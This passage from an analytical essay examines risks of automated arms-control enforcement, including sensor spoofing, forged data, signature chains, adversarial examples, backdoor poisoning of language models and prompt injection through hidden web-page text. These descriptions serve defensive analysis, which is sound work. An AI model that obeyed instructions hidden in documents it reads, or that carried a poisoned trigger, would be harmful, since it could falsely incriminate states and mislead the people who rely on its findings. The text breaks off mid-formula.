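Anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, which would have been evidence of a breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, who later did much to discredit the yellow rain charge, at first thought the Soviet explanation plausible.

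The Soviet claim that bad meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk was false. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party leader at the time, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson's team was able to work in the city that year and asked where each victim had been in the days before falling ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April, which bad meat could not explain. This proof was published 15 years after the deaths.

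An enforcer that discounted American charges against the Soviet Union because of yellow rain would have been wrong about Sverdlovsk and the Krasnoyarsk radar. Sudan presents the same difficulty today. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned the country's leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, alleging that his army had used chemical weapons. As with Al-Shifa, it published no evidence, but the broadcaster France 24 later found signs that the army had used chlorine in two incidents in September 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025). By September 2026 several countries had formally asked Sudan for an explanation, and a former senior OPCW official who had examined newer material told The National (2026) that it looked "on the surface" like a chemical weapons programme. He wanted further investigation, and no international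 inspection has yet proved the charge.

The spread of AI fakes helps guilty governments too, because they can dismiss real evidence as fabricated. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how all the warring parties exploited this doubt during the 2026 war in Iran. An enforcer that became more sceptical of photographs and documents would make fewer false accusations but would also make denial easier.

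### What automation would fix

An automated enforcer would have no policy of its own to promote, which could matter because officials sometimes release intelligence for political reasons. For example, in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones, a former State Department official, argued that American intelligence officers had leaked the Kumchang-ri suspicion to influence policy towards North Korea, and called for an inspection before anyone drew conclusions. Exhaustion would also not cause a machine to ignore a warning. Its designers could make it keep every negative test result and permanently attach every doubt about a source to that source's reports.

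These gains depend on what governments choose to give the enforcer. American agencies controlled the soil from Al-Shifa, and Germany controlled access to Curveball. An enforcer that received only finished reports would have only the evidence that governments had chosen to include. It would often be unable to detect that two reports came from one informant, because intelligence services hide their sources' identities even from allies. A government that wanted to frame a rival could also supply a forgery directly, and the accusation would then look more neutral than it was because the machine had no motive.

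One solution would be to let the enforcer penalise states only on signed data from sensors the parties had agreed on. This would have excluded Curveball's claims, the Niger letters and the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship. It would also have excluded nearly all the evidence from Sverdlovsk, which came from interviews with families and lists of the dead.

A less drastic rule would allow informants and documents to trigger an inspection but never a penalty. That would have worked well for the Yinhe, although China's claim for damages shows that even a search can be expensive for the innocent. It would work less well against a government that refuses entry. Refusal is not reliable proof of guilt, since North Korea refused access for months to tunnels that turned out to be empty.

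## Deceiving the sensors: decoys, false positions, fake images and forged data

An enforcer that accepted only signed readings from agreed sensors would ignore forged letters and lying informants. A rival who wanted to frame a state would then have to deceive the sensors or tamper with their output. The rival could fake or alter the physical scene, a signal on its way to a receiver, stored data or a published image.

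Most military deception has aimed to hide something rather than fake it, and negotiators wrote arms-control rules with that in mind. SIPRI notes that several treaties prohibit deliberate concealment that would impede the parties' remote monitoring of each other. Engineers who design inspection equipment also worry about concealment. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* describes two sets of checks. The inspecting side looks for tampering that would give "a false impression of compliance", while the host makes sure that the equipment is safe and will not reveal secrets. Neither side is responsible for looking for equipment rigged to show a violation, although the same checks might find it. If penalties followed automatically, the host would need to look for that too.

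Hiding a violation is also easier than inventing one, because a government controls its own territory. Someone who wants to frame a state by staging a scene usually has to work on foreign territory, though they can fake a signal, a database entry or a picture without that access.

### Decoys

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, a truck-mounted American rocket launcher. The Washington Post reported in August that Russian drones had spotted the copies and relayed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

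Ukraine used decoys to make Russia waste missiles, and no treaty limited its launchers. But a state bound by such a treaty could be penalized for using decoys for the same reason. Suppose a treaty limits the fictional state of Norland to 20 launchers. Norland owns 18 and protects them with six wooden copies. If the enforcer's image software mistakes three of the copies for real launchers, it will count 21 and report a breach.

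Norland could avoid this by declaring its decoys, but an enemy who saw the declaration would know which launchers to ignore. A confidential declaration to inspectors would be safer, provided nobody leaked it. Sensors that detect heat or radar reflections could also expose a plain wooden copy, though some decoys carry heaters and reflectors to imitate a real launcher.

### False positions at sea

Large ships use the automatic identification system (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position and course by radio so that other ships can avoid them. Websites collect the broadcasts and show the ships on public maps. The messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver cannot tell who sent them.

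Interference can corrupt this picture in several ways. Jamming drowns out the signals from navigation satellites, so a ship's receiver can no longer determine its exact position. Spoofing feeds the receiver a false position, which the ship then broadcasts without the crew intending to deceive anyone. Someone can also send a false AIS message with no ship involved.

A 2021 study by Bjorn Bergman found nearly 100 naval vessels with suspected false tracks between August 2020 and July 2021. One track showed the destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian territorial waters, according to the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*. Bergman told a radio interviewer that the tracks tended to put American and European warships in the contested waters off Crimea, and that someone had worked hard to make them plausible (KENW, 2021). Global Fishing Watch, one of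 the two organisations Bergman worked for, warned in *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* that such data could spark an international conflict.

Satellite pictures showed empty sea where some of the tracks placed ships. News reports placed the same ships in distant ports, according to Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021). The false messages also seemed to come only through receivers on shore, whereas satellites often pick up a real ship's broadcasts as well. These checks showed that the tracks were false but did not identify who had made them.

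False tracks can also hide a violation. In February 2023, soon after Western governments imposed new price caps on Russian oil, four tankers broadcast elaborate false routes in the Black Sea. Global Fishing Watch found that they were hundreds of miles away. An enforcer that relied on AIS would therefore miss violations as well as accuse innocent ships.

Interference has since become routine around the Strait of Hormuz. The maritime data company Windward estimated that it affected nearly 1,000 ships a day during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up* that jamming was again targeting up to 1,000 ships a day in November 2026. Some crews also switch off their transmitters. Both this practice and spoofing were growing in July 2026, as The Maritime Executive reported in *Dark Transits of Hormuz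 and Spoofing Increase as Ships Avoid Omani Route*. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported that in late September independent tracking data showed fewer than ten ships a day passing through the strait in each direction, while the US Navy's figures averaged about 30 a day in total.

In November 2026, while the United States was enforcing a blockade against Iran, a supposed Iranian supertanker named "Khat Shekan", Persian for "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking websites and seemed to sail past the blockade line. Bloomberg's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) pointed out that the ship had no track record. The monitoring company TankerTrackers said within hours that the ship did not exist, and satellite images showed no vessel making the voyage, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz*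 (2026). Around the same time, President Trump said that any Iranian ship that tried to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea".

The Khat Shekan was not a real ship, so nobody could have sunk it, but an automated enforcer could have fined Iran for its reported voyage. A rule requiring a satellite image or radar track before any penalty would have prevented this. The rule would also protect a real ship with a spoofed receiver, because the image or track would show its true position. Waiting for this evidence would delay enforcement by some hours, which matters little for a fine but could let a real blockade-runner escape.

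### Fake satellite pictures

Satellite images can be false. On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. Four days later, Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures that it said showed Ukrainian missile launchers away from their base that day. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, obtained a commercial satellite image of the base from the same date. The vegetation looked different from that in the Russian picture, which indicated that the Russian picture was older than the ministry claimed. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the missile had come from a launcher brought in from Russia.

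That deception needed only a real picture with a false date, but AI can create the whole scene. In 2021 the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues trained a model to redraw a neighbourhood of Tacoma, in Washington state, with the visual features of Seattle or Beijing. They found that the generated images differed from real ones in colour, texture and fine repeating patterns, which could help identify fakes. However, a detector trained to spot one model's fakes may fail if forgers switch to a newer model.

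So far, wartime fakes have often been careless enough to expose by other means. During the 2026 war in Iran, the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times posted what it said were satellite images of an American radar in Qatar before and after its destruction. Researchers traced the supposed picture of the damage to an older Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, which showed cars in the same places.

A more careful forger would move the cars. Comparing a suspicious picture with another satellite's image of the same place on the same day would still work, because the forger cannot alter images that other companies hold. An enforcer should therefore obtain signed images directly from the satellite operators, never from a newspaper or a social media post. The accused state should also be able to submit images from an operator of its choice.

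### The Chernobyl radiation spikes

Russian troops seized the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the first day of their full-scale invasion. Radiation detectors in the surrounding exclusion zone then began to report sharp increases. One detector at the plant, which normally showed a radiation dose rate of about 7.7 microsieverts an hour, reported 58.8 that night and 93 the next morning (Zetter, 2023, *Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*). A Finnish inspector told Zetter that a level above 100 for more than 48 hours would normally trigger an evacuation.

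Ukrainian officials said that heavy military vehicles had stirred up contaminated soil, and news reports such as the BBC's *Chernobyl* repeated this explanation. Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, using assumptions that favoured it as much as possible. They supposed that vehicles had lifted all of the top 3 cm of soil within 50 metres of a detector into the air, and that it stayed there for an hour. Even then, the reading would have tripled at most, but one detector reported 576 times its usual level.

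Readings were back to normal when detectors came back online from 28 February, although military traffic was probably still heavy. A leak from the plant did not explain the earlier increases either, because their pattern did not match a release spreading on the wind.

Ruben Santamarta, an independent security researcher, thinks that someone inserted the numbers into the monitoring system. In *Seeing Through the Invisible*, he counted 63 spikes at 42 stations, slightly more stations than Wood and colleagues had found. The 63 spikes had only 13 different timestamps between them. As many as ten stations, tens of kilometres apart, spiked at exactly the same time, while others nearby did not.

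The sequence of readings was also oddly regular. Eighteen stations sent a single spike and then no further readings. Another 17 sent one spike and later a higher one, with nothing in between. Stations without spikes kept sending normal hourly readings for much of the first night. The public map kept showing the last value it received, so one false number could stay there for hours. A separate network at the plant recorded nothing unusual, even close to detectors that had spiked. The detectors had not spiked during the zone's worst recorded forest fires in 2020 either, although those fires put far more radioactive material into the air than traffic normally does.

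Wood and colleagues favour a less sinister explanation, that military activity disrupted the radio signals between the detectors and their base station. One station that they knew had a backup cable showed no spike, which fits this explanation. Santamarta objects that the messages are digital and include checksums, numbers that let the receiver detect a damaged message. Random interference would have had to turn some messages into valid ones with high readings while leaving others untouched.

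That is a strong argument against random interference, but it doesn't prove deliberate fabrication, which Santamarta describes as only plausible. A fault in the central software might also have given many stations the same false times and values, so the shared timestamps are better evidence of where the error arose than of why. France's radiation safety institute attributed the readings to a technical malfunction, according to Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion?*, the online version of Santamarta's paper.

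Between June and December 2022, an international team led by Ukraine's nuclear regulator measured radiation on the ground, including at places where detector readings had spiked. The team found no new contamination and called the dust explanation "barely plausible", but did not identify the cause. Santamarta reports this in a later Reversemode post, *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'*.

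The readings stored in the detectors could probably have shown whether the spikes were real. Each detector kept its last 12,800 readings, about 17 months' worth at one an hour, so those from February should still have been there throughout the survey. Santamarta knows of no attempt to retrieve them. Ukrainian officials told Zetter that Russian soldiers had taken the hard drive from the server that processed the data.

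Nobody has shown who fabricated the readings, if anyone did. Zetter notes that both governments had access to the system and possible motives. Russia could have wanted to support its claim that Ukraine was building a radioactive "dirty bomb", while Ukraine could have wanted to alarm Western governments or influence where Russian soldiers went.

If a treaty had penalised armies for releasing radiation, an enforcer reading the public data would have seen alarms from 42 stations. But all their readings passed through one central station, so a single fault or intruder could have produced all 42 alarms.

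### Why a shared key is not enough

If each Chernobyl detector had signed its readings, anyone could have checked whether the spikes came from the detectors. How well signing protects the data depends on the kind of code a detector uses and on who holds the keys, the secret numbers needed to produce valid codes.

With a shared-key code, the sensor and the receiver hold the same key. The sensor uses it to calculate a short code from each reading and sends the code with the reading. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the codes differ. An outsider who alters a reading cannot produce the matching code, but the receiver has the key and could produce a valid code for a reading that the sensor never sent.

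Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for test-ban monitoring. If the United States had placed a seismic sensor in the Soviet Union and shared a key with it, the Americans could have trusted the readings because Soviet officials did not have the key. But if the Americans then produced a record of a secret test, the Soviet government could say they had forged it. It could say this even if it had carried out the test, and other countries would have no way to tell who was right.

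The Soviet side would also want to read every message before it left the country, to check that the sensor was not sending out military secrets. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains that a single shared key makes this impossible. If the Soviet side had the key in advance, it could also forge messages, so it could read each message only after transmission.

Digital signatures solve that part of the problem by using two keys. A secret key produces the signature, and a second key, which can be public, can only check it. The host can then read and check every message in advance without being able to forge one. But whoever holds the secret key can still sign a false reading. If the country that supplied the sensor kept a copy of that key, outsiders would again have to take its word.

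### Simmons's chain of signatures

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, which Simmons published in 1988, removes the need to trust any single country. It links together authentication systems that belong to different parties. In outline, a reading would pass through these steps:

1. The sensor records an event and passes the reading to a signing device that the monitoring state supplied. The device adds a signature with that state's secret key.
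2. A device supplied by the host state signs the result with the host's own key.
3. A third party, such as an international organisation, adds its signature in the same way.
4. Every party reads the message and checks all the signatures with the public keys.

A record counts only if every signature is valid. The monitoring state and the host do not have each other's keys, so the monitoring state cannot invent a test and the host cannot replace a real explosion with silence. Only all the parties acting together could forge a record without detection, so each party needs to trust only the device it contributed.

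Simmons's scheme also prevents a guilty state from discrediting old evidence. If the records carried only one signature, a state could publish its own secret key and then argue that anyone might have forged them. Under the scheme this would not work, because a forger would still need everyone else's keys. An arbiter who had never handled the sensor could check the signatures and reach the same conclusion as the parties.

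A chain also offers some protection against key theft. If each of three parties had a 5% chance of losing its key to a spy over the life of a treaty, and the thefts were independent, the chance of all three keys being stolen would be about 1 in 8,000. The thefts might not be independent, because three signing devices with the same faulty chip could leak all their keys at once.

The methods compare as follows:

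| | Shared-key code | One digital signature | Chain of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check a record | Only holders of the secret key | Anyone with the public key | Anyone with the public keys |
| Who can forge one | Anyone able to check it | Whoever holds the secret key | Only all the parties together |
| Would it persuade an outside judge? | No | Only if the judge trusts the key holder | Yes, if the sensor is sound |

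Shared-key codes are faster to compute than digital signatures. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin recommend shared-key codes for most of the data from test-ban inspections and digital signatures for critical evidence. For an automated enforcer, any reading that could lead to a penalty is critical evidence. A 1996 Sandia report, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key methods for the test-ban network because many countries would have to rely on its data.

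Chained signatures allow any party to stop the record by withholding its signature. A guilty host could cut the power to its signing device just before a test. The enforcer would then need a rule for missing data, and a rule that treated every gap as a violation would punish states for storms and power cuts. A rival could also sabotage the device to create a gap.

The signatures that protect sensor data from forgery can also leak secrets. In 1978 the United States considered a plan that would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The plan required signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). But some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same message, and the choice of signature can carry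 a hidden message. In two methods that Simmons studied, the hidden message could be as long as the open one. A sensor could therefore have revealed which silos were full while appearing to report only the agreed facts. Host states have reason to refuse sensors that might do this, even if they have nothing illegal to hide.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature proves which device the data came from, but not that the scene in front of the device was real, as with the sprayed air sampler in Norland. A camera would sign its picture of a wooden decoy launcher, and a ship with a spoofed receiver would sign its false position. Signatures also do not protect against inputs altered to fool the model that interprets them, or against a real breach staged to blame another state.

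Simmons recognised part of this limit. The 1988 paper assumed that the parties already had a sound system for collecting data, and dealt only with forgery and changes after collection. *Authentication in Arms Control* (Tolk, 2015) therefore uses "authentication" to mean both establishing that the data came unaltered from the right equipment at the right time and establishing that the equipment itself reports accurately.

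Both sides can gain some confidence in the equipment by choosing it at random. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes that the two sides design a measuring system together and build several copies. The host examines the copies first. The inspectors then pick one to use and at least one more to take home and examine closely.

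Suppose there are ten copies of a device, someone has secretly altered some of them, and a close examination always finds an alteration. If the inspectors use one copy and take another home to examine, the cheat succeeds when the first is altered and the second is clean. The cheat's best chance of this is about 28%, achieved by altering five copies. If the inspectors take two copies home, the best chance falls to about 18%. For an automated enforcer, the accused state should also be able to take copies home, since it has the most to lose from a device rigged to report a breach.

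Examining a sensor cannot reveal that the scene it recorded was staged. To detect the staging, the enforcer needs a sensor that works on a different principle, or an inspector who can walk up to the launcher and examine it by hand. Each additional kind of sensor adds another feature that a deceiver must imitate at the same time. For example, a wooden launcher may look right from a drone, but it will not leave the tracks of a loaded 16-tonne truck.

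## Attacking the model: adversarial examples and poisoned training data

A genuine, signed picture of a real scene can still lead to a false accusation if the model misinterprets it. An attacker can cause such an error by altering the model's input or corrupting its training data.

### How a small change crosses the boundary

An image classifier treats a picture as a list of pixel brightness values. During training, software adjusts the model until it gives high scores to pictures labelled "launcher" and low scores to the rest. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form a boundary between the two answers. Only the training examples determine where that boundary is, so it can lie very close to an ordinary picture in a direction that no example covered.

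An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it. If *x* is the original picture, *f(x)* is the model's correct answer and *δ* is the change, the altered picture *x + δ* is an adversarial example when

*f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)*, with *‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

Here *‖δ‖* is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest change allowed. A common limit lets each brightness value change by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. Someone who wants to frame a state needs the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as *f(x + δ)* = "launcher".

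Tiny changes to an image's pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, adds the results and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. A picture with no launcher scores −3. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 1% of the brightness range, each in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 to +2, and the model reports a launcher. Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.05, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model that has handled ordinary noise for years can therefore still fail when someone attacks it.

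### Hiding an object and inventing one

*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), an early study of attacks on object detectors, distinguished hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there. Its printed patterns succeeded up to 92.4% of the time at distances of 1 to 25 metres. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) also reported preliminary results with stickers that made a detector report nonexistent objects.

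A hiding attack helps a state conceal its own violation, while an appearing attack can frame a state that complied. Most research has concerned hiding attacks, so there is less evidence about false accusations. The two can also overlap. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) describes a pattern that made cloud detectors report clouds in a clear scene. A monitor that discarded cloudy images might then discard an image that would have cleared the accused state.

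Attacks on radar images can cause missed detections and false alarms at the same time. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, weakened the echoes of ships in stored synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. The detector's misses rose from 4% of ships to 41%, and its false alarms rose from about 4 per 100 images to 102. The attack was designed to disrupt detection in general, so the result does not show that someone could place a false ship where it would incriminate a particular country. Reproducing the effect outside a computer would also require a jammer. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on target recognition in SAR images as of late 2025.

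### How much the attacker needs to know

An attacker with full access has a copy of the model and can calculate which changes to an input would raise the model's score fastest. An attacker with only query access submits inputs, observes the outputs and searches by trial and error. An attacker with neither can build a similar model, attack that and hope the attack also works on the original. In the radar study, images that Zhang and colleagues designed against one detector also reduced the accuracy of five others.

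Keeping the model secret makes an attack harder but not impossible, and secrecy is difficult to reconcile with a treaty because states would want to examine the model before accepting penalties based on its output. Anyone who can examine it fully can also search for inputs that fool it. One compromise would be to let each party's experts test the model at a guarded site, with their queries limited in number and recorded.

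### Patterns seen from above

If the camera signs each image, changing the stored pixels would invalidate the signature. An attacker would then have to place the adversarial pattern in the physical scene, and sceptics have good evidence that it is hard to make this work when the camera is overhead.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the American research organisation RAND, tested printed patterns in the Californian desert. They attached patterns up to 1.2 metres wide to a Jeep and laid others beside its route, while a drone filmed mostly from about 120 metres. When they inserted patterns digitally into pictures, a detector trained on satellite images reported many objects that were not there. In the drone footage, they found no frame in which a printed pattern worked.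 Even in a digital test, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect.

The failure was partly due to scale. One pattern was 160 pixels wide in satellite pictures where each pixel covered 30 centimetres, so it represented an object 48 metres across. The printed version was about 40 times smaller. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patterns did produce false detections, so printing alone had not destroyed the effect.

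Attackers have done better since then, though only at hiding vehicles. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) had full access to their detector and put printed sheets on the roofs of real cars. From about 40 metres up, the sheets cut the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present to 20–34% of normal. From 60 metres the effect was less reliable, and in one sunlit test the confidence stayed at 75%. Simulated rain, snow, fog and other weather weakened the best roof pattern only a little, from a 73% reduction to 64%. But a random pattern of the same size gave a 29% reduction, so some of the effect came from covering the roof.

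The camera's height and angle seem to matter more than the weather. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports simulations in which a decal fooled one model in 69% of cases when the camera looked almost straight down from 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. The researchers then photographed printed decals on toy cars, at distances that matched the simulated heights, and none of the 21 attempts worked. With so few attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, about the same as in the simulation.

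Shrestha and colleagues also found that digital demonstrations look so much stronger because the pattern can be tailored to one picture. Such a pattern erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal itself, while one that had to work on every vehicle and from every viewpoint erased only 6.5%. An attacker who prints a pattern usually faces the harder task, because they cannot know exactly how the camera will see it. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) tested three types of detector and similarly found that more practical attacks tended to be less effective.

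The sceptics' case is even stronger for satellites. At 30 centimetres per pixel, one of Woo and Lee's roof sheets would cover about four pixels by three, too few to carry much of a pattern. A larger pattern would be conspicuous, and a pattern designed for a camera would do little to a radar or heat image. An attacker who wanted to fake a launcher might find it easier to build a wooden decoy. A decoy can also fool a human reviewer, but a person would see at once that a printed pattern is not a launcher. A quick human check before any penalty would therefore defeat most attacks that use printed patterns.

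### Seismic and nuclear-safeguards models

Digital attacks also work on pictures of nuclear equipment. In *Deep Deception*, Farley and Katinas of Sandia National Laboratories attacked an accurate model that recognised cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. The model misclassified every altered picture, although people could not see the changes. The attack again required altering the image data, which would be harder if cameras digitally signed their images.

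Safeguards inspectors could also use machine learning to analyse readings from a plant's own instruments. *Exploiting Internet of Things (IoT) Data Streams* warns that someone who intercepted and altered these readings could hide the diversion of nuclear material. Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, note that inspectors make limited use of operators' data, partly because tampering is hard to rule out.

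*Towards robust, reliable earthquake detection with deep neural networks* used adversarial attacks to expose weaknesses in published earthquake detectors. An attacker who could not alter the data would have a much harder task, because imitating an explosion would require shaking the ground at several distant stations, each at the moment when waves from the supposed site would arrive.

Some of these models are not reliable enough even without an attacker. *Nuclear explosion monitoring with machine learning*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a model that separates earthquakes from explosions but is not accurate enough for millions of recordings a day. The model's developers considered false positives "mere annoyances" and misses unacceptable. As with NET-VISA, that preference would not suit automated enforcement.

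### Superhuman Go programs that lost to weak players

Experiments with the board game Go suggest that greater capability may not make a model harder to fool. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to exploit KataGo's mistakes, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs could beat this attacker, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to recognise. Human experts learned the trick and also used it to beat KataGo.

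*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added examples of the trap to its training. For the second, the researchers put another version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to resist. For the third, they built a Go program around a different type of neural network. They trained new attackers against each defence, and these attackers could query the defended program but not inspect its internal numbers.

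| Defence | Positions searched before each move | Games the new attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known traps, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known traps, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, different attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring trap, which beginners can easily learn to avoid. The defended programs had learned to handle the variations they had trained against, but not the trap in general.

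These results suggest that an enforcer could outperform human analysts on nearly every case and still make an absurd mistake when a rival had searched for one. They also show that the order of moves matters. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but the attacker could then adapt to the defence. If the parties froze the enforcer's model by treaty, a rival would have years to look for a weakness.

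Go differs from treaty enforcement in ways that may help the defender. A Go program must move every turn, whereas an enforcer can wait for data from another sensor. The attackers also trained by playing many games against their target, and a treaty could limit that kind of practice. More computation helped the Go program in some cases. The attacker that won 81% of games when its opponent searched 512 positions won only 4% when the opponent searched 4,096.

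### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker has chosen. A common form is a backdoor, which makes the model err only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model passes them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions tested how many poisoned documents it takes to compromise a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Into the training data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce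 gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would be impractical for a large model.

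Producing gibberish is much simpler than accusing a chosen country of a breach, and nobody knows whether training a model to do the latter would take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also poisoned the assistant training with examples that taught models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data.

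Image models can have backdoors too. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes one in a model that classified land use from overhead pictures. *ODPure* (2026) lists three kinds of backdoor, which can make an object detector mislabel an object, miss it or report a "ghost" object in an empty place. A ghost object is the most dangerous of these errors for an innocent state. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of military object detection, notes that attacks developed for simple classifiers may not carry over directly to detectors. It adds that testers would notice a model that always failed on one type of object, so an attacker would prefer one that fails only when a trigger is present.

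Treaty monitors are unusually exposed to poisoned training data because breaches are rare, which leaves few real examples to learn from. At a conference on test-ban monitoring, Barama (2025) noted in *Limits of explosion discrimination for monitoring efforts with machine learning* that seismic data from explosions is limited. Designers can add simulated explosions, but whoever writes the simulator influences what the model learns. Much of the remaining data would have to come from the parties, since only they can say what was happening at their own mines, factories and bases.

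A party to a treaty might be entitled to supply a fifth of the training data, whereas an attacker who poisons a language model has to slip documents into a vast collection of web pages. The party could label its own suspicious explosions as mining blasts, so the model would learn to ignore them. Or it could supply pictures of its own launchers that all shared an irrelevant detail common at a rival's bases, and the model might learn to treat that detail as a sign of a launcher. Each picture and label would be genuine, so signatures would not reveal the problem.

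### Instructions hidden in documents

An automated enforcer might also use a language model to read news reports, company records and social media posts. Anyone who can publish a web page could then hide instructions in it, for example in white text on a white background, telling the model to treat a shipment as proof of a weapons programme. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text and may not distinguish between them.

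Removing invisible text would stop only the crudest attempts, because an instruction can also be written in an ordinary sentence. The earlier rule that documents may trigger an inspection but never a penalty would protect better, because a hidden instruction could then cause only an unnecessary inspection.

### Which defences help

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data with their correct labels. This makes a model harder to fool but less accurate on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 image classifiers trained this way. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday pictures, they classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, even though the attack could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255. Their accuracy on unaltered pictures was 8.5 percentage points lower than that of undefended models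 of the same design. On a simpler test with ten categories, the most robust model still got about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong.

These figures do not apply directly to a treaty monitor, which would have fewer categories to tell apart. But because innocent events are so common, even a small loss of ordinary accuracy could matter a great deal. In the earlier test-ban example, one extra wrong flag per 1,000 events would add about 33 false alarms a year.

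Another defence gives a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the computer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original barely alters the whole cloud of noisy copies, so it cannot change the vote much, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains. If the winning answer has probability *p*, above one half, and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, no change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result:

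*R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)*

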